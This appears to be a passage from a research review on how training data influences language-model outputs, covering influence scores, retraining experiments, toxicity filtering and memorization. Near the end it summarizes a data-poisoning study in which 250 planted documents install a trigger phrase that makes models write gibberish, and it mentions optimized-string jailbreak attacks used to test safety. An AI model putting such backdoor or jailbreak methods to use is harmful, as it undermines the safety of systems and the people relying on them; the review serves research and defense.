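The influential passages raised the probability of the answer more than passages that state the fact did, which agrees with the results of Yu and colleagues. The increases were small, even though the influential passages were among the highest ranked in the whole corpus. A rise of 2.11 percentage points would be about 0.19 nats if the answer started at a probability of 10 percent, and only 0.04 if it started at 50 percent. A normal training step averages over many passages, so a step on a single passage probably overstates the effect of adding one more copy to an ordinary batch. These figures are averages, so a few facts could have had a passage with a much larger effect.

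Many of the top passages are obviously related to the fact but don't state it. For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, almost 40 percent of the top ten passages state the fact, and another 40 percent match at least part of one of the two names in the fact. One question asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. The model seems to learn from other passages which answers are common. For a question about where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor who shares his first name.

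Some top passages have no apparent connection to the question. For a question about where Cadillac was founded, the highest-ranked passage advertised a podcast about games and comics. So a passage that doesn't state the fact can be either a real influence or an error of the method, and the averages in the table include both.

The gap may also depend on model size. Chang and colleagues trained smaller models on the same text and found that the influential passages stated the fact more often as the models grew and as training went on. The gap had narrowed but not closed in the largest model. Dai and colleagues and Yu and colleagues retrained far smaller models, so their results may understate how much the text that states a fact matters in a large one.

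### Replacing text during pretraining

Instead of retraining a large model from the beginning, researchers can repeat a short stretch of its training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. They looked for facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right later. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the relevant documents in the training text that followed, and trained the model from there for 150 or 500 steps.

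They chose the documents by wording, not by influence scores. In a milder version, they replaced every document that contained both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", which made up 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but remained 30.7 to 66.5 points above always guessing the most common answer. When they instead replaced every document that contained either name, 17.3 to 43.7 percent of the total, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either version, so the larger replacement did not just disrupt training in general.

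Documents containing both names were therefore not necessary in the stretch of training that the researchers changed. Documents that mention only one of the names apparently also contributed, which fits the partial matches that Chang and colleagues found among their top passages. But the researchers didn't change the earlier text. By the end of each of the four stretches that Nadkarni and colleagues repeated, between 75 and 95 percent of the training steps had come before the change. The model may have almost learned a fact from that earlier text and needed only a little more to answer correctly.

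The researchers ran a similar test on multiple-choice exam questions from three datasets. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents that matched it best according to BM25. Accuracy on the chosen questions fell by between 12.7 and 41.5 points but always stayed well above guessing. For the smaller model on SciQ, a set of science questions, it fell from 89.8 to 48.3 percent, while guessing the most common answer would score 25 percent. In exploratory tests, replacing 2,000 documents per question made very little difference compared with replacing 1,000.

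When the researchers moved matching documents from the next stretch of training to an earlier point, the larger model's accuracy on SciQ questions it had not yet learned rose from 11.9 to 59.4 percent. Such documents could therefore help a model learn an answer earlier, although replacing them did not always prevent learning.

Training noise was visible here too. Runs that repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point with the same text correctly answered only 78 to 90 percent of the exam questions that the original run had answered correctly. The researchers attribute this to small differences in computation when training is spread over many processors. They ran each version three or five times and compared it with these repeated runs.

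### How repetition hides a source

None of these experiments showed that a model needed any single document, because all of them removed text in groups. The smallest group was 40 examples for each of 50 facts. If a model can no longer answer correctly after such a deletion, the group mattered, but a correct answer doesn't show that the group was unimportant, because copies or paraphrases elsewhere may have supplied the same information.

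Yu and colleagues tested how this redundancy affects the scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on documents about 50 invented functions, each of which returns the same value, such as a made-up word, for every input. Because the functions were invented, the model could only have learned them from these documents. The number of documents about each function, N, ranged from 1 to 50, and every document was worded differently. The researchers measured what share of a function's N documents were among the N that a method ranked highest. A random ranking would put about 2 percent of them there at any value of N.

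EK-FAC and TRAK both missed a larger share of the relevant documents when the model learned an answer from more of them. With one document per function, EK-FAC found it 70 percent of the time and TRAK about 90 percent. With 50 documents per function, EK-FAC found 45 percent of them and TRAK less than 10 percent.

The usual loss explains part of this. If p is the probability that the model gives to the next word in a training document, then

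$$\text{gradient of the usual loss} = (1-p) \times \text{gradient of the changed loss}$$

where the changed loss is the negative logarithm of p/(1 − p), the odds of that word. When p is 0.5, the usual gradient is half as large as the changed one. At 0.99, it is only a hundredth. A model that has learned a fact from 50 documents predicts the fact confidently in all of them, so the very words that taught it the fact add almost nothing to the scores. Other words in the same documents, which the model predicts less well, then dominate the ranking. Chang and colleagues suspect something similar in their model, where passages that state the fact became less common among the top results for facts that occur more than 10,000 times, though they think that faulty questions explain some of the decline.

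When it used the changed loss and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring words, EK-FAC found every document at every value of N. On a harder task with invented sorting rules, the correction was only partial, raising the average share from 19 to 55 percent. It helped TRAK with the 50 real facts but not with the invented functions.

The usual score may still correctly estimate the effect of adding one more copy of a text, since that effect is very small when the model already predicts the text confidently. The changed loss estimates this effect less accurately, but in the test with real facts it was better at finding text whose removal harms the answer. Every copy of a fact can therefore have a low influence score even if the model learned the fact only from those copies.

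To find out whether a model depends on a source, researchers would have to delete it and all other text from which the model could learn or infer the same thing, including paraphrases. Nadkarni and colleagues came closest when they replaced every document that mentioned either of the names in a fact, which was up to 44 percent of the documents in one short stretch of training.

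## Toxic output: influential documents compared with influential tokens

The retraining experiments deleted or replaced whole sentences, examples or documents. But a page of web text may contain one insult among two thousand harmless words, and a single score for the page doesn't show which words influence the model. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) scored both whole documents and individual tokens to find the training text that leads language models to write toxic language.

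How concentrated influence appears can depend on whether it is measured by document or by token. Suppose 2 percent of the tokens in a corpus carry all the influence, in equal parts. If these tokens fill 2 percent of the documents from beginning to end, those documents hold all the influence. If every document instead contains the same number of these tokens, all documents are equally influential, and the top 1 percent hold only 1 percent of the influence.

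### Deleting the highest-scoring documents

Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They divided the corpus into about 490,000 chunks of 2,048 tokens, which they call "documents". Each chunk is four times as long as the sequences in the 2023 study.

The queries came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts with completions. The researchers kept the completions that the classifier Detoxify rated as toxic, averaged the gradients of their log-probabilities, and used EK-FAC to score every chunk against this average. A chunk therefore ranks high if it makes toxic completions more likely in general, even if it has little effect on any particular one. The scores omit the factor 1/N, so they don't measure how many nats one copy contributes.

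The researchers then deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of the chunks and trained a new model each time. They had each model write 25 continuations of every test prompt. For each prompt, they recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether any continuation scored at least 0.5.

Deleting up to 10 percent of the chunks lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half lowered it by 33 percent, but perplexity on ordinary text worsened by 21 percent and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13 percent. The paper describes no control with random deletions. Losing half its training text would probably harm any model, so much of the decline in general performance may not depend on which chunks the researchers deleted.

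A simpler filter reduced toxicity more with the same model. When the researchers replaced every chunk that Detoxify rated above 0.25 with clean text, the average toxicity of the worst continuation fell by 39 percent, from 0.557 to 0.339, and perplexity did not get worse. The filter had an advantage because Detoxify also graded the results and the replacement text kept the corpus at its full size. Even so, the result shows that removing whole documents can reduce toxicity. The influence ranking therefore probably had a small effect because it selected many of the wrong documents, rather than because nearly every document contributes a little toxicity.

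### How token scores add up

The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the document's influence score is also a sum:

$$\text{document score} = \sum_j s_j, \qquad s_j = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_j(\theta)$$

Here ℓ_j is the loss on token j, and f is now the average log-probability of the toxic completions. High-scoring documents often contained many common tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation and the word "the". Each may contribute very little to the score, but a chunk can hold two thousand of them. A single token with a very large score can also put a harmless document at the top of the ranking.

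To remove the effect of common words, Coalson and colleagues subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic completions from its influence on toxic ones. They then kept only the tokens with the top 1 percent of scores. For each document, they counted these tokens, added up their scores, rescaled the count and the total to run from 0 to 1, and took the harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high.

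The table applies these steps to three invented chunks. Common words are assumed to have the same influence on toxic and non-toxic completions.

| Invented chunk | Token scores | Document score | After subtraction | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an abusive passage | 30 tokens at 5, the rest at 0.1 | 352 | 150 | 0.46 |
| Harmless, with many common words | All 2,048 tokens at 0.2 | 410 | 0 | 0 |
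| Harmless, with one outlier | 1 token at 500, the rest at 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.06 |

The abusive passage comes last in the original ranking. Subtraction moves it above the common words, but only the harmonic mean moves it above the outlier. Even with the correction, the researchers occasionally found high-scoring outliers, such as documents that mostly repeat the same tokens.

### Influence in a handful of tokens

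Grosse and colleagues had already divided influence among tokens in 2023, but usually in a different way. They assign each token the part of the gradient that arises at its position. This part also depends on all the earlier tokens and on the later ones whose predictions that position affects. If the model gathers information about a sentence at its final full stop, the full stop may receive a high score even though removing it would change little. The method also gives the score for learning to predict a token to the token before it, so in "President George Washington", the score for learning to predict "George" goes to "President".

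They also tried to work out what erasing a token would do. For a token the model must predict, this means dropping its term from the loss, which corresponds to the score that Coalson and colleagues use. For a token the model reads as context, they replaced its internal representation with zeros, but did not find this satisfying.

Which tokens count as influential can depend on how influence is defined. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares token scores from EK-FAC with those from another method on 400 training examples, and attributes the differences mainly to how each method defines a token's influence.

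Grosse and colleagues noticed that when a sequence's influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, the sequence often appeared irrelevant to the query. They therefore marked a sequence as spurious if its token scores a_j satisfied

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}{\sum_j |a_j|} > \frac{2}{3}$$

If k tokens have equal scores and the rest score zero, this ratio is 1/√k. It is 1 for one token, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three, so the rule catches only extreme cases. In the table, it would mark the chunk with one outlier, whose ratio is 1, but not the chunk of common words, whose ratio is 0.02. The chunk of common words would still rank above the abusive passage.

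A sequence can also pass the test when its influence comes mostly from shared words. One query asks for false information about Canada, and the completion includes a joke that the rock band Nickelback is the government's official band. An influential sequence for the 810-million-parameter model is about a Nickelback song. Its score is 2.57 nats, and its influence is concentrated on the words it shares with the completion. The paper normally shows only sequences below the threshold, so this one presumably passed.

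Grosse and colleagues left open whether the sequences they marked are errors of the method or have a real influence. Discarding them all could remove genuine sources, since a fact may depend on one or two words in a long passage. Yu and colleagues found, using their invented functions, that scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens made the relevant documents easier to find. A few high token scores can therefore indicate a relevant document, although ten tokens is many more than the two that would lead the 2023 rule to reject a sequence.

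### Penalizing 2 percent of the tokens

Coalson and colleagues used their token scores to change training without deleting any text. They went through the documents in order of the harmonic mean, selecting the high-scoring tokens and one neighbour on each side, until they had 20 million tokens, or 2 percent of the corpus. They then trained the model with this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j$$

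T is the set of selected tokens, and p_j is the probability the model assigns to token j. With λ = 0, the selected tokens stay in the model's context, but the model is not trained to predict them. With λ = 1, the researchers' usual setting, training lowers the probability of these tokens.

In four models with 160 million to about 1 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the average toxicity of the worst continuation by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the reduction as a factor of 4 to 10 for both explicit and implicit toxicity, but that range fits only explicit toxicity. For implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes, the original paper reports reductions by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8 on the same prompts.

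The loss in general performance varied by model. Perplexity worsened by 3.6 percent for Pythia-160M, compared with 21 percent when half of its corpus was deleted. For Llama-3.2-1B, the largest of the four models, it worsened by 29 percent. The researchers suggest that the larger models lost more performance because they had too little training data.

Coalson and colleagues also varied how many tokens they selected for Pythia-410M. Penalizing the 5 million highest-ranked tokens lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 57.5 to 28 percent, and penalizing the top 20 million lowered it to 8.5 percent. The first quarter of the tokens thus accounts for about 60 percent of the reduction. The effect is concentrated near the top of the ranking, but that quarter still contains 5 million tokens, so the effect does not depend on a few toxic phrases.

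Including neighbouring tokens made a large difference. Without them, 43 percent of prompts still had a toxic continuation. That version penalized at most 10 million tokens, the top 1 percent, but the number of tokens doesn't explain the difference, because penalizing only 5 million with neighbours included worked better. Token scores therefore seem to identify the right part of a text more reliably than the exact words to penalize. With two neighbours on each side, 45 percent of prompts had a toxic continuation, probably because the selection included too much harmless text.

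### Why the unit is not the only difference

Matlin and colleagues attribute the failure of document deletion to removing whole documents when the toxic text occupies only a small part of each. But no experiment in the paper changes only the unit from documents to tokens. The successful experiment also subtracted the influence on non-toxic completions, ranked the documents differently, included neighbouring tokens, and penalized text instead of deleting it.

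The version with λ = 0 comes closest, because it removes the selected tokens from the loss without penalizing them. The table compares it with the other treatments on Pythia-410M.

| Treatment | Toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Replace documents that Detoxify flags | 0.36 | 33.4% | 20.6 |
| Ignore 2% of tokens (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 26% | 20.8 |
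| Penalize 2% of tokens (λ = 1) | 0.14 | 8.5% | 21.9 |

In slides about the work, Coalson and colleagues call filtering the identified tokens ineffective, but ignoring them reduced both measures by about half without worsening perplexity. That is a larger improvement than Pythia-160M showed when half of its documents were removed, so better targeting probably accounts for much of it. It is unclear how much comes from using tokens and how much from the corrected scores.

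The further reduction from the penalty doesn't measure how much the selected tokens originally contributed. Ignoring a token changes its weight in the loss from 1 to 0, while penalizing it changes the weight from 1 to −1. If effects were linear, penalizing a token would have twice the effect of ignoring it. The penalty would also teach the model to avoid similar language it had learned from other text.

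Fine-tuning experiments support this. Coalson and colleagues applied the penalty to models that had already finished pretraining, including Pythia-2.8B, which was trained on a different corpus. The toxicity of the worst continuation still fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9. The penalty came too late to prevent these models from learning toxic language, so it must have suppressed what they already knew.

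*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) more directly compares filtering documents with filtering tokens. Filtering tokens gave a better trade-off between removing an unwanted capability and keeping the others. However, the study selects text with a classifier instead of influence scores, and notes that highly influential tokens could get past the classifier. The results support filtering tokens rather than whole documents, but the study doesn't measure how influence is distributed among tokens.

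### Safety and fine-tuning examples

Deleting whole examples can work better when the examples are shorter and the ranking is more accurate. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests even when none of the examples looks harmful.

The team ranked the examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses, then fine-tuned models without the top 20 percent (about 188,000 examples). Their method compresses the gradients and ignores curvature, so it ranks examples but doesn't measure their influence in nats. They tested each model with an attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

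| Model | All examples | Random 20% removed | Top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 |

Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the success rate in every model, by 2.7 to 15 points more than random removal did. The removed examples came from all parts of the collection, including 8 percent of one set of maths problems and 39 percent of a set about jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Some were refusals of harmful requests, so the top-ranked examples were not all bad advice.

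For Llama 3.2 1B, the team also varied how many examples they removed. The success rate fell from 38.0 percent to 35.0 after they removed 5 percent of the examples, to 33.7 after 10 percent, and to 30.3 after 20 percent. The first quarter of the removed examples accounts for about 39 percent of the total drop, only somewhat more than the 25 percent expected if all of them mattered equally. The standard errors are as high as 1.5 points, so the difference could be noise. Either way, the loss of safety does not seem to come mainly from a few thousand top-ranked examples.

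Removing 40 percent raised the success rate back to 39.0 percent. Reddy and colleagues saw the same effect at a lower level of removal when a language model chose which examples to remove based on their content. They suggest that excessive filtering begins to remove examples that support safety.

A very small group of examples can still have a large effect if a model trains on nothing else. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier work by He, Xia and Henderson, who used gradients to select 100 harmless-looking examples and fine-tuned a model on those alone. More than 70 percent of attacks then succeeded, compared with 13 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. In a collection the size of Tulu 3, those 100 would make up about one in every 9,400 examples, and their effect would compete with that of the rest.

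## Cases in which a few examples decide the output

In most of the language-model experiments so far, influence was spread over so many sequences that no single one had much effect. For some outputs, though, one training example or a few hundred can decide whether the model gives a right or wrong answer, or whether it produces normal text or gibberish.

### Rare examples in a long tail

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains why an accurate model may have to rely on single examples. He treats each class in a classification task as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up much of the data, so even a big training set contains many of them only once or twice.

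Suppose a training set of n photographs includes one picture of an unusual bird, and its label can't be inferred from the other pictures. The model must either memorize the label or get it wrong. Memorizing it helps if similar birds turn up later, which is likely if they make up about 1/n of all photographs and unlikely if they are much rarer. One picture isn't enough to determine which is the case. To get the benefit of the rare examples that help with later photographs, the model therefore has to memorize the unhelpful ones too, including some with wrong labels.

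Feldman calculated the average cost of failing to fit an example that appears only once. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives the average frequency of a subpopulation seen once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

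He applied this to a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that fit none of these roughly 8,500 examples would add about 7 percentage points to an error rate that could otherwise be as low as 15 percent. Failing to fit one of them would add only about 0.001 points. A single example can therefore decide the answers for its own subpopulation and still have a negligible effect on overall accuracy.

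*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to inputs that combine several rare features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

### Test images that depend on one training image

Feldman defines the memorization of a training example as the change in the probability of its own label when it is left out:

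$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

The probabilities average over training noise. If 95 percent of networks trained on an image label it correctly, and only 20 percent of networks trained without it do, the image's memorization is 0.75. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image. Both are differences in the probability of a correct answer, so they are not in nats.

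Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorization and influence by training each network on a random 70 percent of the images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

A training image counted as a strong influence if it raised the probability of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15 and had a memorization score of at least 0.25.

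| Dataset | Test images with a strong influence | Share of the test set | Test images with exactly one strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

More than 90 percent of the test images in every dataset did not depend strongly on any single training image. Of those that did in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, almost nine in ten depended strongly on just one.

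Feldman and Zhang then retrained CIFAR-100 networks without the strongly influential training images, which numbered at most 1,015. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72 to 45 percent. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, and the 888 images accounted for 2.4 of them, so the deletion hardly changed accuracy on the other 9,112.

Some of these pairs are artifacts of how researchers collected the datasets. Pairs with influences above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked very similar without coming from the same series. Noise near the threshold also affects the exact counts. When Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 selection twice with 2,000 networks each, about 82 percent of the pairs in either list appeared in the other.

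Training on 70 percent of the images can also exaggerate the estimate of an image's influence, because a similar image that could replace it is missing 30 percent of the time. Suppose either of two training images is enough for the network to recognize a test image. Leaving one of them out of the full dataset would change nothing, but each could have an estimated influence of up to 0.3. That test image would have two strong influences, so this problem is unlikely to explain the many test images that have only one.

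### News reports with one close match

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to text. For each of three collections (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia), they trained 400 language models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. They measured accuracy as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly. A memorization of 0.2 means that accuracy on a document was 20 percentage points higher in the models that had trained on it than in the models that had not.

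For most of the test news articles, each training article had an influence close to zero. A few test articles were strongly influenced by one or several training articles, and the strongest pairs were almost identical texts. One Reuters report about archaeologists in Israel appeared in both the training and test sets under slightly different web addresses. Training on one copy raised accuracy on the other by 38 points. The increase was 12 points for two versions of an Associated Press report about the former pope Benedict XVI, 7 points for two differently worded accounts of a hockey game, and 4 points for two reports of a turkey recall.

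A text with many near-copies usually has low memorization by this measure, because models trained without one copy probably trained on another. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between memorization and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

These models had much more opportunity to memorize than most large language models do, because they went through their training documents 60 times. They began to overfit after about five passes. Even so, 85 percent of the news articles never rose above a memorization score of 0.2.

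### How many copies verbatim recall takes

When a model recites a famous passage word for word, the passage usually has many sources in the training data. Grosse and colleagues chose six famous passages or quotations that an assistant could complete and searched for the training sequences that influenced its completions. For each, the 100 most influential sequences all contained nearly the same words as the passage.

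The most influential training sequence for a passage from the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452 nats on the 52-billion-parameter model, enough to raise the completion's probability by about 57 percent. The highest score for the opening sentence of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* was only 0.009 nats. The model may still have memorized that sentence, because another copy can add very little to a completion that is already almost certain.

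In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into pretraining text 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times to find out how many copies a model needs to memorize a passage. They first removed matching documents from the corpus, so they knew how many copies it contained. In a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on it, but a difference in verbatim recall appeared only at 16 copies.

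The number of copies needed for memorization also depends on the model's size, the corpus and when the copies appear in training. Larger models memorized text from fewer copies, and the same number of copies had a weaker effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. By the end of training, a 1-billion-parameter model no longer retained text that had been inserted only during the first quarter.

In the models trained on the smaller corpus, a single copy of each test question was enough to raise accuracy on three sets of questions. Answering a question, or choosing between a few options, is easier than reciting a passage because it requires much less information.

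Training methods also affect whether a model recites its training text. The developers of Apertus, a family of open language models, left selected tokens out of the training loss to prevent verbatim recall. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models did not recite the test passages, even after seeing them 128 times.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reviews this kind of evidence and concludes that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition. Ordinary training data seems to contain exceptions. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined text that a model called Comma produced without a prompt. In 1,767 cases, the output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The first 50 tokens of the longest match occurred a median of 25 times in that data. They occurred at least 100 times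 in 40 percent of cases, but only once in 18 percent.

Finding a text only once in the corpus doesn't prove that the model learned it there or saw it only once in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier findings that models can complete some texts word for word without having seen them in exactly that form.

Matches in computer code require similar caution. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares models with reference models that had less exposure to the same code. OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6 percent of one set of Python functions almost word for word, but its reference model completed 1.2 percent. Across all experiments, 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the samples were completed almost word for word only after the additional exposure.

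Random data removes this ambiguity, because no other text could help a model guess it. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on random strings of 100 binary digits. They counted a string as memorized when a model predicted at least 90 percent of its digits correctly.

After training on 100,000 strings, the models learned a new set faster than they had learned the original one. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after one exposure. But by the end of training on the new set, such models had forgotten the original strings.

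### A few hundred planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues studied documents that an attacker adds to the training data to change a model's behaviour. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and tested whether such documents could make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase while otherwise responding normally.

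The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The larger models trained on proportionally more ordinary text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the team tested a switch from English to German and when it planted examples in fine-tuning data. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the language switch.

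The 250 documents are a tiny part of the corpus, but they work as a group. Souly and colleagues did not measure what any one of them contributed. Since 100 documents were not enough to produce the behaviour, no single document could have done so, and removing one of the 250 would probably change little. Influence in this case may be extremely concentrated relative to the corpus and still be spread fairly evenly among the planted documents.

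The result seems to conflict with the finding that a larger corpus weakens the memory of a repeated passage. This may be partly because the larger corpora in the poisoning study usually went with larger models, which need fewer copies. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Another possible reason is that the words of an ordinary passage also appear elsewhere, followed by different words, whereas a trigger phrase presumably appears almost nowhere except in the planted documents.

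### When little other text bears on the output

In each of these cases, the training data contains little else that would teach the model the same output or a different one. The influence formula suggests why this matters so much. Consider a single direction in which the parameters can move. Suppose k relevant sequences each supply an amount c of the loss's curvature in that direction, and all other text supplies a total of r. The Hessian is an average over N sequences, so its value in that direction is (r + kc)/N, and the two factors of N cancel:

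$$\text{influence of one copy} \approx \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{g}{(r+kc)/N} = \frac{g}{r+kc}$$

Here g is the product of the query and training gradients in that direction, signed so that a positive value raises the completion's probability. In the table, g and c are both 1.

| Relevant sequences (k) | Curvature from other text (r) | Influence of one copy | Influence if the other text doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
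| 1 | 0 | 1 nat | 1 nat |
| 250 | 0 | 0.004 nats | 0.004 nats |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 nats | 0.0005 nats |

If no other text affects the direction, the size of the corpus makes no difference. One sequence can then have a large influence, as with a random string or an unusual photograph. If 250 sequences share the direction, each has a small influence, even though the output depends entirely on the group. For most outputs, a lot of other text affects the direction, and the amount grows with the corpus, so each copy matters less. Factual answers probably vary widely between these extremes, depending on how many other pages bear on the fact.

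This picture is simplified, since real text rarely leaves a direction completely free and training does not stop at an exact minimum. It also doesn't explain why 250 planted documents succeed where 100 fail. When r is zero, the earlier formula for removing k identical copies divides by zero, so the influence estimate is least reliable for predicting the effect of removing a group that has no substitute in the rest of the data.

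These experiments do not show how often a language model's ordinary outputs depend on so few sources. Wei and colleagues and Souly and colleagues planted the text they studied, and Grosse and colleagues chose passages they expected the model to have memorized. The image experiments covered whole test sets, but their results may not apply to language models, because classifying a photograph is very different from writing a paragraph.

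Zhang and colleagues studied more ordinary output, 24,576 articles written by Grover, a news-writing model with 1.5 billion parameters. The strongest influences on these articles were only about half as large as those on real news articles. But they searched only about 2 million of the articles Grover was trained on, so they could have missed the main source of a generated article.

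## How much of the pattern comes from the estimation method

Researchers calculated most of the language-model influence scores with a formula, and errors in it can affect the two findings differently. If every score is ten times too small, each sequence looks less influential than it is, but its share of the total stays the same. If only some scores are wrong, the shares change too.

### Sequences with large gradients

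An influence score depends on how far a training sequence moves the parameters and on how well that movement lines up with the query. A sequence that the model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, so it moves the parameters far. Even if only a small part of this movement affects a given query, that part can exceed the whole movement from a more relevant sequence. Such a sequence can therefore rank high for many unrelated queries.

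Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, correct for this by dividing each score by the size of the movement:

$$\text{relative influence of } z = \frac{\text{influence of } z}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)\rVert}$$

The denominator is the size of the sequence's gradient after it is multiplied by the inverse Hessian, which is proportional to how far one extra copy of the sequence would move the parameters. A second version divides by the square root of the sequence's influence on itself, which limits the change in the model's predictions instead of the change in its parameters.

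In the invented example below, a model has two parameters. Query 1 depends only on the first and query 2 only on the second, and each query gains 1 nat per unit of movement in its parameter.

| Invented sequence | Movement of the two parameters | Distance moved | Influence on query 1 | Relative influence on query 1 | Influence on query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unusual text) | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 nats | 0.6 | 0.04 nats |
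| B (relevant to query 1) | 0.02 and 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 nats | 1.0 | 0 nats |

Sequence A ranks first for both queries by ordinary influence, but B ranks above it for query 1 by relative influence. A has 60 percent of the combined influence on query 1 but only 37.5 percent of the combined relative influence. B's relative influence would still be 1.0 if B moved the first parameter by only 0.00002, so a relative score doesn't measure how large an influence is in nats.

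Barshan and colleagues tested the correction on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. With ordinary influence, the lists contained 4,869 different images, and the classifier gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.511. With relative influence, the lists contained about 26,430 different images, and the average probability was 0.928.

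Unusual examples may rank highly because they do affect the model. For each of 100 test images of handwritten digits, the researchers removed the top-ranked training image and retrained a logistic regression with the same random seed. Removing the images chosen by ordinary influence changed the model about ten times as much as removing those chosen by relative influence. Relative influence therefore gives more specific explanations partly by discounting a real effect. But logistic regression meets the assumptions of the influence formula, so this result doesn't prove that high scores for odd text in a language model reflect equally real effects.

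Gradient size alone could produce the concentration that Grosse and colleagues measured. If 1 percent of sequences moved the parameters 20 times as far as the others, and all sequences aligned equally well with the query, that 1 percent would have about 17 percent of the influence. But the same sequences would then rank highest for every query, whereas the examples published for the 52-billion-parameter model are mostly relevant to their own queries.

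Gradient size may still explain part of the concentration, even though Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores for different factual queries. A document with a large gradient can raise the probability of one answer and lower that of another, so it could rank at the top for one query and at the bottom for another while the correlation stays near zero.

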